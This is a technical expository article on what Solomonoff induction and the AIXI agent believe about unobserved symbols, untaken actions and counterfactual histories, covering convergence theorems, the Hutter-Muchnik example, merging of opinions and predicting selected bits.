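# What Solomonoff predictors believe about events they never observe

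## What a universal predictor is and what its guarantee covers

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an idealized mathematical method for predicting a sequence of symbols. Before each new symbol, it assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. It averages the predictions of every explanation that a computer could run, giving more weight to explanations that take fewer bits to write down. Its best-known property is a convergence theorem, which guarantees that if any computable random process generates the sequence, the predictor's probabilities approach those of the process.

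After a long run of successful predictions, what does such a predictor know about what did not happen? This matters once somebody uses the predictions to make a choice. Someone choosing between two doors has to compare what lies behind each but will see behind only one. "Know" and "believe" refer here only to the probability the predictor assigns and whether it is close to the true one.

### Strings, measures and semimeasures

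The data are strings of symbols, and 0 and 1 are enough for most purposes. The notation $x_{1:t}$ means the first $t$ symbols of a sequence, and $x_{<t}$ means the symbols before the $t$-th. If 0101 continues with a 0, *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2006) calls that 0 on-sequence and the 1 that could have come instead off-sequence.

A measure $\mu$ assigns to each finite string the probability that the sequence begins with it. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of any other string is the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions, as it is for the empty string, so $\mu(x)=\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)$ for every $x$. For example, a fair coin gives every string of $n$ bits the probability $2^{-n}$. The predicted probability that symbol $b$ follows $x$ is $\mu(b\mid x)=\mu(xb)/\mu(x)$.

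A semimeasure replaces the equality with an inequality, $\nu(x)\ge\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)$, so the probabilities of the two continuations can sum to less than the probability of $x$. For example, a program might print a 1 and then flip a coin. On heads it prints 1s forever, and on tails it enters an endless loop and prints nothing more. Then $\nu(1)=1$, $\nu(11)=\tfrac12$ and $\nu(10)=0$. The remaining $\tfrac12$ is the probability that the program prints nothing after the first 1.

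Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the use of semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one, to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns probability at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never converges on the right answers. A universal predictor therefore can't be computable. The next larger class consists of the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a computer can approximate from below by running programs for longer and longer and adding up probability as output appears. The estimate never decreases, but nobody can tell how much further it will rise. This class does contain a universal member. Sterkenburg regards the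 semimeasure mainly as a formal device for obtaining a universal predictor, and he is dismissive of interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the universe ends.

### Complexity and the universal mixture

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print $x$ and stop. A string of one million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can count to a million. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of around a million, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. The definition extends to anything a program can specify, including a number $n$ or a measure $\mu$. For example, $K(\mu)$ is small for a fair coin and larger for a coin whose bias takes forty arbitrary digits to state. Switching to a different universal computer changes $K$ by at most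 a constant that does not depend on $x$. This constant matters less for long strings than for short ones, but Sterkenburg points out that the right choice of computer can shift the complexity of any particular string by as much as one likes. $K$ is also incomputable, although an algorithm can approximate it from above.

Now feed the universal computer an endless stream of coin flips in place of a program. The universal semimeasure $M$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

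$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal computer, which writes its output from left to right and never erases, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and the sum runs over the minimal programs whose output starts with $x$. A given ten-bit program has probability 1 in 1,024, and a given twenty-bit program about one in a million. Because a short program prints 1s forever, $M$ gives a million 1s at least that program's probability, whereas a fair coin gives them $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

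Up to a constant factor, $M$ is also a mixture: the sum of $2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$ over all lower semicomputable semimeasures $\nu$. A mixture of two hypotheses shows how such a predictor learns. Suppose one hypothesis is "always 1" and the other is a fair coin, each with weight one half. After ten 1s, the coin's share of the weight has dropped to 1/1,025, and the mixture assigns probability 1/2,050 to a 0 on the next step. The probability of this unobserved symbol comes entirely from the coin, the hypothesis that the data have nearly eliminated.

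The property that drives the theory is dominance. For every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$ there is a constant $w_\nu>0$, roughly $2^{-K(\nu)}$, such that

$$M(x)\ \ge\ w_\nu\,\nu(x)\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

In the two-member mixture the constant is one half, so the mixture gives every string at least half the probability that the coin gives it. $M$ also dominates the fair coin, so $M(x)$ is never zero and the ratio $M(xb)/M(x)$ exists for every finite history $x$, including those that never occurred. $M$ therefore always defines a counterfactual belief, meaning a probability for an outcome given an event that did not happen, but this does not guarantee that the probability is accurate.

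Since some programs stop or loop, $M(0\mid x)$ and $M(1\mid x)$ always add up to less than 1. Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale at every step:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

If $M$ gives probability 0.3 to a 0 and 0.6 to a 1, normalised $M$ gives them one third and two thirds. There are other ways to normalise. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) write in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that most researchers have kept the unnormalised version for technical convenience and that the choice seldom matters, though it does in the case their paper studies.

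### Solomonoff's theorem and its two conditions

Suppose that a computable measure $\mu$ generates the whole sequence. Then, with $\mu$-probability 1, the difference between $M(b\mid x_{<t})$ and $\mu(b\mid x_{<t})$ goes to zero for each symbol $b$. The total error is finite as well. For binary sequences,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}\ \approx\ \tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu),$$

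where $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ is the average over the sequences that $\mu$ produces, each counted in proportion to its probability, and the last step ignores an additive constant. With a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the squared errors over all time add up to about 347 on average. The predictor can then be off by 0.1 or more on at most some 35,000 steps, again on average. That is few for an infinite sequence, but the bound leaves open when those steps occur. Total squared error of this kind is still the main yardstick in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies how robust learned versions of the predictor are.

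The first condition is that a computable source generates every symbol in the sequence, including those nobody wants to predict. Sterkenburg calls this an inductive assumption like any other, though a very broad one, and cites the statistician Schervish's quip that nature may not share statisticians' computational limits. When the condition fails, the theorem does not apply, even if large parts of the sequence are perfectly regular.

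The second condition is that the bound is an average over the sequences $\mu$ produces, and "with probability 1" is also measured under $\mu$, so individual sequences can be exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik built a universal semimeasure whose predictions fail to converge to one half on a sequence that passes every computable test for being the output of a fair coin. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proposes predicting instead from the single computable measure that best explains the data, which avoids this problem by keeping the total squared error finite along every such random sequence.

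For events that did not happen, what matters more is how the average treats the histories that the source passed over. Dominance allows a small calculation. Let $x$ be a history that the source could have produced. Starting afresh from $x$, the predictor still dominates the true continuation, now with the constant $w_\mu\,\mu(x)/M(x)$, and since $M(x)$ is at most 1, the expected total squared error from there on is at most

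$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{\mu(x)}.$$

For a history that had one chance in a million, the extra term is about 7, which is small compared with 347. But the term grows without limit as $\mu(x)$ goes to zero, and the theorem gives no bound for a history that the source could never have produced. $M$ still makes predictions after such a history, and the theorem guarantees nothing about their accuracy.

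A companion result does not assume that a source generates the data. It uses logarithmic loss, which is $-\log_2 p$ when the predictor gave probability $p$ to the symbol that occurred. On every individual sequence, the total loss of $M$ exceeds that of any semimeasure $\nu$ in the mixture by at most $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$, or roughly $K(\nu)$ bits. This bound covers only the observed symbols. The loss does not depend on how the predictor divided the remaining probability among the other symbols, or on what it would have predicted after a different history. Because the bound applies to the total, lower loss on some symbols can offset higher loss on others.

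### Predictors that act

The predictor described so far only observes, but an agent in reinforcement learning also acts. At each step $t$ the agent performs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the record of these actions and percepts. A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action. Its value in a given environment is the total reward it is expected to collect from the current history up to some horizon. The choice of horizon matters because some rewards come late. Hutter (2003) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that in chess, where the only reward comes with a win, an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly.

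An environment in this setting is a chronological semimeasure, which *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) writes as

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

the probability of the percepts when the actions are as stated. Whatever stands to the right of the double bar is an input and has no probability of its own. The word "chronological" adds that percepts may depend on past and present actions but not on future ones. A drinks machine makes a simple example: tea with probability 0.9 if somebody presses A, never if somebody presses B, and no figure at all for how likely anybody is to press A. The same object turns up under the name "online semimeasure" in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026), with inputs to classify in the place of actions and their labels in the place of percepts. There too, one lower semicomputable member dominates all the others.

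AIXI is the agent that Marcus Hutter built on this foundation. It weighs every program that could be the environment by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way later. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, fits the definition on one line:

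$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $k$ is the present step and $m$ the last. The innermost sum is the total weight of the programs that output exactly those percepts when given the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that contradict the history. Because the maximums and sums alternate, each later choice can depend on what the agent has seen by then.

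A world with two buttons illustrates the rule. Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so the shorter has four times the weight of the longer. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. The right button gives 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer. On the last step, the expected reward is 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right, so AIXI presses left. With five steps remaining, AIXI can press right once to learn which program is true, then keep pressing right if it gave a reward and switch to left if it didn't. This plan has an expected total reward of 2.6, against 2.5 for pressing left five times, so AIXI tries the right button. AIXI therefore takes the value of information into account, but it calculates that value using its own weights. If the longer program were 20 bits long, AIXI would press left all five times.

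Like $M$, AIXI is incomputable. It is also what the literature calls a Cartesian agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such an agent as interacting with its environment from outside, with a policy that no event in the environment can overwrite.

Solomonoff's bound carries over to this setting, with predictions conditioned on the agent's actions. For a computable environment, AIXI's probability for the next percept, given the history and the action taken, converges to the true one. But Hutter points out in his 2003 article that to choose well, the agent must compare the action it takes with the ones it does not take, so it needs correct probabilities for those too. Convergence along the actual history does not guarantee them.

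### Three kinds of unobserved event

One kind of unobserved event is a symbol that could have come next but didn't. For example, a source might print a thousand 0s when each step had a small chance of a 1. The theorem applies to the 1 as much as to the 0, but it concerns the difference between the predicted and true probabilities, and convergence of their ratio holds only for symbols that actually occur. When the true probability is tiny, a tiny difference can still leave the predictor wrong by a large factor.

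Solomonoff's theorem also does not cover predictable bits in a sequence whose other bits have no computable source. In 00 11 11 00 11 and so on, every second bit copies the one before it, so the copies are easy to predict. But the bits in between may follow no computable law. In that case no computable measure generates the whole sequence, and the theorem does not show that $M$ will learn to predict the copies. Hutter still listed the question as open in 2009. Two years later, Lattimore and colleagues showed that normalised $M$ does learn to predict such bits, but unnormalised $M$ is not guaranteed to. They were also interested in classification. A program that learns to name handwritten characters sees pairs of image and label, and the labels follow fairly simply from the images, but nobody has a computable law for which images people will produce.

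The remaining kind of unobserved event is the percept that would have followed an action the agent did not take. The bound applies to an average over histories, weighted by probability. Once a fixed policy chooses the actions, any history containing a different action has probability zero, so the bound does not limit the prediction error there. AIXI can therefore hold a false belief indefinitely about an action it never tries. In the two-button world, an agent that has pressed left ten thousand times has received a reward of 0.5 each time. Both programs predicted all of those rewards, so the odds between them are still four to one.

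## A symbol that could have appeared but never did

Hutter and Muchnik described a source that could print a 1 at any step but has printed only 0s. The predictor's probability for a 1 approaches the true probability, as Solomonoff's theorem requires, but exceeds it by a factor that grows without limit.

### The example

At step $n$ their source prints a 1 with probability $\tfrac12 n^{-3}$, whatever it printed before, and otherwise a 0. A 1 has probability one half at the first step, 1/16 at the second and 1/54 at the third. The probability that no 1 ever comes is the product of the probabilities of a 0 at every step:

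$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\Big(1-\tfrac12 t^{-3}\Big)\approx 0.450$$

This source therefore produces an endless run of 0s with probability 0.45, so any theorem that holds with probability 1 must also hold on that sequence.

Write $0_{<n}$ for a string of $n-1$ zeros. To print $0_{<n}$ and then a 1, a program needs little more than a description of $n$, so $K(n)$ bits plus a constant are enough. $M$ therefore gives the string $0_{<n}1$ a probability of at least $2^{-K(n)}$ times a constant. It can't give it much more. For different $n$ these strings exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and a computer can approximate each of them from below. By a theorem of Leonid Levin's, no assignment of probabilities with those two properties exceeds $2^{-K(n)}$ by more than a constant factor. $M(0_{<n})$ itself never falls below a positive constant, because a short program prints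 0s forever. Dividing one by the other gives

$$M(1\mid 0_{<n})\ \asymp\ 2^{-K(n)},$$

where $\asymp$ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between two positive constants.

$K(n)$ is at most about $2\log_2 n$, so $M$'s probability for the 1 is at least a constant times $n^{-2}$. The true probability falls faster, as $n^{-3}$, so the ratio of $M$'s probability to the true one grows at least in proportion to $n$. At step 1,000 the true probability is $5\times10^{-10}$. With the constant set to one, $M$'s is at least about $10^{-6}$, which is at least about 2,000 times too high. The real constant depends on the choice of universal computer, so 2,000 is only illustrative, but the ratio grows whatever the constant is. Both probabilities still go to zero, so their difference does too.

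The excess comes from programs that print 0s up to some step and then a 1. A thousand 0s are consistent with a program that prints its first 1 at step 1,001. The true source is also in the mixture, but its contribution to the probability of a 1 shrinks as $n^{-3}$ and soon becomes smaller than that of these programs.

How much they contribute depends on how easy $n$ is to describe. A fixed program can compute $2^k$ from $k$, so $K(2^k)$ exceeds $K(k)$ by at most a constant, and $K(k)$ is at most about $2\log_2 k$. So at step $2^k$, $M$ gives the 1 a probability of at least about $1/k^2$. With the constant again set to one, this bound is 1 in 100 at step 1,024 and 1 in 400 at step 1,048,576, where the true probability is about $4\times10^{-19}$. Most numbers of that size have no short description. The values of $2^{-K(n)}$ over all $n$ sum to at most 1, so they average less than two in a million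 over the half million numbers between $2^{19}$ and $2^{20}$.

### Difference for every symbol, ratio for one

Solomonoff's theorem covers the difference between $M$ and $\mu$ for every symbol, whether or not it comes next. Hutter and Muchnik state it together with a result they credit to Péter Gács, that the ratio $M(x_n\mid x_{<n})/\mu(x_n\mid x_{<n})$ for the symbol $x_n$ that does come next goes to 1, also with $\mu$-probability 1.

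In the example, the on-sequence symbol 0 has a true probability of 0.9999999995 at step 1,000, and $M$ gives it about 0.999999, so the ratio is very close to 1. The gap of about one in a million barely affects that ratio, but it is far larger than the true probability of 1, which is $5\times10^{-10}$. The ratio can fail to converge to 1 only for an off-sequence symbol whose true probability has no positive lower bound. If the probability of 1 had stayed at or above 0.01, its ratio would also have converged to 1 as the difference vanished.

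It may seem odd that the theory's finite error bounds allow a factor that grows forever. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, proves a bound on the ratio itself:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Bigg[\bigg(\sqrt{\frac{M(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}}-1\bigg)^2\Bigg]\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The average on the left includes the case where the 1 appears at step 1,000. If the ratio there is 2,000, the squared term is about 1,900, but that case has probability $5\times10^{-10}$, so it adds only about one millionth to the sum. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the right-hand side is about 69. The bound can hold even with a contribution like this at every step, because the contributions are of order $2^{-K(n)}$ and have a finite total.

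Hutter also gives a smaller version of the example in which every constant is known. The mixture has two members: the true source, which gives a 1 the probability $\tfrac12t^{-3}$ at step $t$, and a rival, which gives it $\tfrac12t^{-2}$. The true source produces 0s forever with probability 0.450 and the rival with probability 0.358, so an endless run of 0s favours the true source by a factor of only about 1.26. If the two start with equal weights, the rival's share falls from 0.5 to a limit of about 0.44. The mixture's probability for a 1 is then about $2.2\times10^{-7}$ at step 1,000, roughly 440 times the true value, and this factor grows in proportion to $t$.

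$M$ can overestimate the rare symbol's probability by any factor, but can underestimate it by at most a fixed factor. Dominance gives $M(0_{<n}1)\ge w_\mu\,\mu(0_{<n}1)$, and $M(0_{<n})$ is at most 1, so $M$'s probability for the 1 is always at least $0.45\,w_\mu$ times the true one. Normalising raises the predictions for both symbols, so it slightly worsens the overestimate.

### When the ratio matters

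Whether the ratio matters depends on how large a loss a 1 could cause. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected losses under $M$ and under the truth differ by at most the difference between the two probabilities, which vanishes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same assumption when it extends its bounds on prediction errors to general losses.

Now let the stakes grow, so that a 1 at step $n$ costs $n^2$. Hutter and Muchnik don't discuss losses, and this calculation is not theirs: it multiplies their two probabilities by an invented cost. The true expected loss at step $n$ is

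$$n^2\cdot\tfrac12 n^{-3}=\frac{1}{2n},$$

which is 0.0005 at step 1,000 and goes to zero. Under $M$ the expected loss is at least a constant times $n^2\cdot n^{-2}=1$, so it never vanishes. A tighter estimate makes things worse. A program can state the number of digits of $n$ first and then the digits, so $K(n)$ is at most about $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n$, and the expected loss under $M$ grows at least as fast as $n/(\log_2 n)^2$.

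Suppose an insurer offers to cover each step for a premium of 0.01. Someone who knows the source buys cover for about the first 50 steps and then stops, but someone who relies on $M$ buys it every time from some step on, whatever the constants are. With the constant set to one, they buy it from the start and pay 10,000 over the first million steps, compared with an expected loss of about 7 without insurance.

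A prize of $n^2$ in place of the loss would lead the same person to buy worthless lottery tickets forever. At powers of two, a loss that grows only as $(\log_2 n)^2$ is enough to keep $M$'s expected loss above a positive constant. None of this contradicts Solomonoff's theorem, because the theorem bounds errors in probability, while decisions depend on probability times stakes.

### What would have followed the 1

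The example so far concerns the probability of a 1. Someone deciding whether to cause a 1 would also want to know what would follow it, and the data may not help with that at all.

Take two hypotheses. Under both, as long as only 0s have appeared, a 1 comes at step $n$ with probability $\tfrac12n^{-3}$. Under hypothesis $A$, every symbol after the first 1 is a 1. Under hypothesis $B$, every symbol after it is a 0. Let their prior weights be $w_A$ and $w_B$. By Bayes' rule, the odds after $n$ zeros are

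$$\frac{w_A\,A(0_{1:n})}{w_B\,B(0_{1:n})}=\frac{w_A}{w_B},$$

because $A(0_{1:n})=B(0_{1:n})$ for every $n$. That is the whole proof. Two hypotheses that give the same probability to everything observed keep their prior odds forever.

If $A$ takes 10 bits to describe and $B$ takes 13, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of $A$. A mixture of the two then gives probability 8/9 that if a 1 came now, another 1 would follow. This probability is the same at step 10 and at step 10 million, even if $B$ is true and the correct probability is zero.

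Once a 1 appears, the next symbol shows whether $B$ is true. If it is, that symbol is a 0, to which the mixture gave probability 1/9, so the predictor incurs a one-time logarithmic loss of about 3.2 bits. This is well within the bounds on its total loss. A predictor that only watches incurs this loss only if the event occurs. An agent that avoids the event because of what it believes would follow might never discover that its belief is false, so the same argument applies to actions that an agent never takes.

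The full mixture $M$ also contains every other program that prints $n-1$ zeros and then a 1, and these programs can make the counterfactual belief worse. Suppose the true source is Hutter and Muchnik's. Along the actual sequence of 0s, its share of the posterior weight never falls below a fixed positive number. If a 1 came at step $n$, its share would be proportional to $n^{-3}/2^{-K(n)}$, which is at most a constant times $1/n$ and so goes to zero as the run of 0s gets longer. The weight would shift to programs that were always going to print a 1 at exactly that step.

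Prior odds still aren't arbitrary, because they favor short programs, and this often leads to sensible answers. Suppose a source prints each of its three symbols twice in a row, and has so far produced thousands of 00s and 22s but no 1. The rule "every symbol comes twice" is shorter than the rule "every symbol comes twice, except that 1 comes three times". If the exception takes 10 extra bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that a first 1 would be followed by exactly one more. Most people would give the same answer, for much the same reason. But the prediction depends entirely on assuming that such exceptions are rare, and thousands more 00s and 22s would not support it any further.

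The choice of universal computer matters more here than it does for observed symbols, because observations never change the odds between two hypotheses that agree on all the data. A different computer might describe $B$ in 10 bits and $A$ in 13, and the odds would then be 8 to 1 the other way. For symbols that do occur, data eventually outweigh any such difference in description length.

### Why merging of opinions does not help

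In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that seems stronger than Solomonoff's because it covers the entire infinite future rather than only the next symbol. It requires absolute continuity, meaning that whenever the predictor gives an event probability zero, the true source does too. Under this condition, the total variation distance between the predictor's forecasts and the true source's goes to zero with probability 1 under the true source. This distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any single event, including events that no finite amount of data could settle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* applies the theorem to the claim that all ravens are black, which covers infinitely many ravens. If the claim is true, a Bayesian predictor whose mixture contains the true source gives it a probability that tends to 1.

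A mixture of $A$ and $B$ dominates both, so the theorem's condition, absolute continuity, holds whichever is true. Let $B$ be true and let the odds be 8 to 1 for $A$. The two hypotheses differ only on futures that contain a 1, and after 999 zeros the probability that a 1 ever appears is about $2.5\times10^{-7}$. The total variation distance between the mixture and the truth is 8/9 of that, or about $2.2\times10^{-7}$. It shrinks toward zero, as the theorem requires, at a rate of roughly $1/n^2$. But the mixture still gives probability 8/9 to a second 1 after a first, when the true probability is zero.

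The theorem bounds errors in the probabilities of future events *given the actual past*. A belief about what would follow a 1 is a ratio of two such probabilities, the probability of "a 1 now and another after it" divided by the probability of "a 1 now". At step 1,000 the mixture assigns these events probabilities of $4.4\times10^{-10}$ and $5\times10^{-10}$, and the true values are 0 and $5\times10^{-10}$. The mixture's probabilities are therefore within $10^{-9}$ of the true ones, but its ratio is about 8/9 and the true ratio is 0.

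In general, if two forecasts differ by at most $d$ on every event, then their conditional probabilities given an event of probability $p$ differ by at most $2d/p$. Merging sends $d$ to zero, so this bound also goes to zero if $p$ stays at, say, one tenth. If a source prints a 1 a tenth of the time, beliefs about what would have followed a 1 at the latest step therefore become accurate, even if a 0 came instead. In the earlier example, however, $2d/p$ is about 890 at step 1,000, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

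The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the ratio $Z_n$ of the true probability of the first $n$ symbols to the predictor's probability of them, which converges to a positive limit. The distance between the two forecasts is the average absolute difference between $Z_n$ and its limit, divided by $2Z_n$, where the average weights each possible future by the predictor's probability for it. If $B$ is true, the ratio is exactly 1 after any number of 0s. A 1 followed by another 1 would change it to 0, and a 1 followed by a 0 would change it to 9. These changes are large, but they add very little to the distance because the futures that contain them have a total weight of $2.5\times10^{-7}$ at step 1,000.

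Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, points to a different gap in the theorem. He describes two forecasters who agree on everything except two events. The first gives one event probability $10^{-6}$ and the other probability zero, and the second does the reverse. Absolute continuity fails in both directions, so the theorem does not apply. Vovk replaces it with a betting game that does not require absolute continuity. A sceptic bets against both forecasters at the prices their probabilities imply, and can do so in such a way that either the forecasts converge in total variation or his winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit.

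Vovk's result covers more pairs of forecasters, but it does not settle the disagreement between $A$ and $B$. Their forecasts converge, so the result does not guarantee that the sceptic can make unlimited money betting against either. In fact he can't, because each hypothesis gives the endless run of 0s a probability of 0.45. If he starts with 1 unit and never goes into debt, he can hold at most $1/0.45$, or about 2.2 units, however he bets. A ticket that pays out on "a 1 and then another 1" has a positive price under $A$ and a price of zero under $B$, and no run of 0s shows which price is right.

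### When the supposed event has probability zero

Finally, suppose the true source prints only 0s. Then $\mu(0_{<n}1)=0$, and the probability of a symbol $b$ after the 1 would be $\mu(0_{<n}1b)/\mu(0_{<n}1)$, which is zero divided by zero. The source defines no correct probability for $b$, so a predictor cannot be proved to approach one.

$M$ still gives a prediction, because $M(0_{<n}1)$ is of order $2^{-K(n)}$. After 999 zeros and a hypothetical 1, it divides its weight among programs such as "999 zeros, a 1, then 0s forever", "999 zeros, then 1s forever" and "repeat 999 zeros and a 1". Each program needs a description of the number 1,000 and a few extra bits. The number of extra bits depends on the universal computer and largely determines which continuation is most probable under $M$.

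Even someone who knew all of the source's probabilities could not say what would have followed a symbol with probability zero. Consider two programs that both print 0s forever, one of which also contains an instruction to switch to 1s if a 1 has ever appeared. The instruction never runs, so the two programs define the same measure and differ only in their code. To say what would have happened after a 1, one needs a description of the source that specifies how it responds to inputs it never receives. A chronological semimeasure specifies how an environment responds to actions, including those a policy never takes. If an agent instead uses a single distribution over everything, including its own choices, then conditioning on a choice it knows it will not make requires dividing zero by zero.

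## Repeated bits inside an unpredictable sequence

In the last section, a computable source produced every symbol, so Solomonoff's theorem applied. It no longer applies to a sequence like 00 11 11 00 11, in which each even-numbered bit copies the one before it but the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Someone might choose the odd-numbered bits on a whim or read them from an uncomputable list.

Normalised $M$ still learns to predict the repeated bits. Unnormalised $M$ can fail because, on some sequences, it keeps assigning a sizeable probability to the sequence ending halfway through a pair.

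### Why the standard guarantees fall short

Hutter raised the question in a 2005 book and again in his 2009 list of open problems, where he remarked that any child would soon spot the copies. He had AIXI in mind, because an agent's observations may contain much complicated material that has no bearing on its rewards. If a computable source produces that material, the predictions remain accurate, but nobody knew what happened when the source wasn't computable. According to Lattimore and colleagues, experts failed to solve the problem for six years.

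One obvious candidate for a computable source tosses a fair coin for each odd bit, then copies the result to the next bit. If the odd bits really come from coin tosses, it is the true source, and both versions of $M$ learn the copies with probability 1. But if the odd bits are arbitrary, this measure is only one hypothesis among many.

The bound on logarithmic loss holds on every sequence, so it comes closer to showing that $M$ learns to predict the copies. The coin-and-copy hypothesis loses one bit on each odd bit and nothing on its copy, so $M$ loses at most $n+c$ bits over $n$ pairs, where $c$ is a constant. If $M$ also lost a full bit on every odd bit, it could lose at most $c$ bits on all the copies together, and its errors on them would have to fade. But $M$ may predict the odd bits better than a coin does. If it loses only 700 bits on the first 1,000 odd bits, the bound allows it to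 lose $300+c$ bits on their copies.

A mixture of two hypotheses shows that this can happen. Suppose 90% of the odd bits are 1s. One hypothesis is coin-and-copy. The other gives a 1 probability 0.9 at each odd position and gives the copy probability 0.8. On average, the first loses 1 bit per pair, and the second loses about 0.79 bits (0.47 on the odd bit and 0.32 on the copy). If they start with equal weights, the odds after 100 pairs are about two million to one in favor of the second. The mixture then keeps predicting each copy with probability about 0.8, although no copy has ever failed.

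$M$ avoids this problem because it also contains a hypothesis that gives 1s probability 0.9 at odd positions and copies exactly. Every computable hypothesis has a corrected version like this one. On an incomputable sequence, though, the weight in $M$ may keep moving from one hypothesis to another without settling. $M$ itself can be corrected in the same way, by keeping its predictions for the odd bits and replacing the rest with exact copying. If $M$ dominated this corrected predictor, $M$'s errors on the copies would have a finite total. But $M$ need not dominate it, because the corrected predictor need not be lower semicomputable. Each prediction of $M$ is a ratio of two numbers that a computer can approximate only from below, so an estimate of the ratio can go up or down as programs run longer.

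### What normalised M learns

Lattimore and colleagues proved their positive result for every total computable rule. A rule here is a function $f$ that takes the bits so far and returns either a value for the next bit or a blank, which means no prediction. For the copying pattern, $f$ returns the last bit after an odd number of bits and a blank after an even number. Another rule might set every tenth bit to 1 if the previous nine contain an odd number of 1s and to 0 otherwise. A rule is total computable if one program computes it and finishes on every finite string, including strings that never occur.

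Let $\omega$ be an infinite sequence on which $f$ is never wrong, and suppose $f$ names a bit at infinitely many positions $n_1,n_2,\ldots$ Then

$$\lim_{i\to\infty}M_{\text{norm}}(\omega_{n_i}\mid\omega_{<n_i})=1.$$

The theorem holds whatever the other bits are, but it does not guarantee that the predictor will predict them well. It also gives no rate of convergence. The published proof is for binary sequences, and Lattimore and colleagues expect it to extend to any finite alphabet.

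### Why the wrong bit dies out

Let $x$ be the history at a position where $f$ outputs the bit $b$, and let $\bar b$ be the other bit. The next bit is never $\bar b$, and the proof has to show that the normalised probability of $\bar b$ goes to zero. This probability is $M(x\bar b)/(M(x0)+M(x1))$.

We run every program on the universal computer and compare its output with the rule. If the output contradicts the rule, we cut it off just after the first bit that does so and list the program with the shortened output. Under the copying rule, for example, a program that prints 00 11 10 11 is listed with the output 00 11 10. Suppose one listed program, $p$, is the beginning of another, $q$. The output of $q$ then extends the output of $p$, so both contain the same first contradiction, and their shortened outputs are identical. We can therefore remove $q$ without losing any outputs. After all such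 removals, no program on the list is the beginning of another, so the list is prefix-free, and by Kraft's inequality the weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$ add up to at most 1.

The total has no such limit for $M$ in general. A program that prints 0s forever counts towards 0, 00, 000 and every longer run of 0s, so the sum of $M$ over all strings is infinite. Cutting at the first contradiction makes each program count once.

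The cut-off programs therefore assign probabilities to separate finite strings, and a computer can approximate these probabilities from below. By Levin's theorem, which the last section used for runs of 0s, no such assignment exceeds the universal discrete distribution $m$ by more than a constant factor. Here $m(x)$ is the probability that a universal computer, fed coin flips, prints exactly $x$ and stops, and it equals $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor. Every program that prints $x\bar b$ is on the list or extends a program that is, so $M(x\bar b)$ is at most a constant times $m(x\bar b)$.

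The remaining steps are short. A program that prints $x\bar b$ needs only a few extra bits to print $xb$ instead, so $m(x\bar b)$ and $m(xb)$ differ by at most a constant factor. The denominator $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is at least $M(xb)$. For some constant $C$, then,

$$M_{\text{norm}}(\bar b\mid x)\ \le\ C\,\frac{m(xb)}{M(xb)}.$$

The string $xb$ is a beginning of the actual sequence, so the whole theorem now depends on how $m/M$ behaves along that sequence.

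Both $m$ and $M$ measure how easily a computer produces a string, but $m$ counts only programs that stop exactly at its end. For a string of $n$ 0s, $M$ stays above a positive constant as $n$ grows, while $m$ falls as $2^{-K(n)}$, because a program that stops has to specify $n$. In a 2010 note, Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved that $m/M$ goes to zero along every infinite sequence. The ratio need not go to zero on strings that don't all belong to one sequence. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, point out that it stays between two positive constants on the strings 01, 001, 0001 and so on. Each of these strings ends at its first 1, so a program can stop there without specifying the length separately, and no infinite sequence begins with more than one of them.

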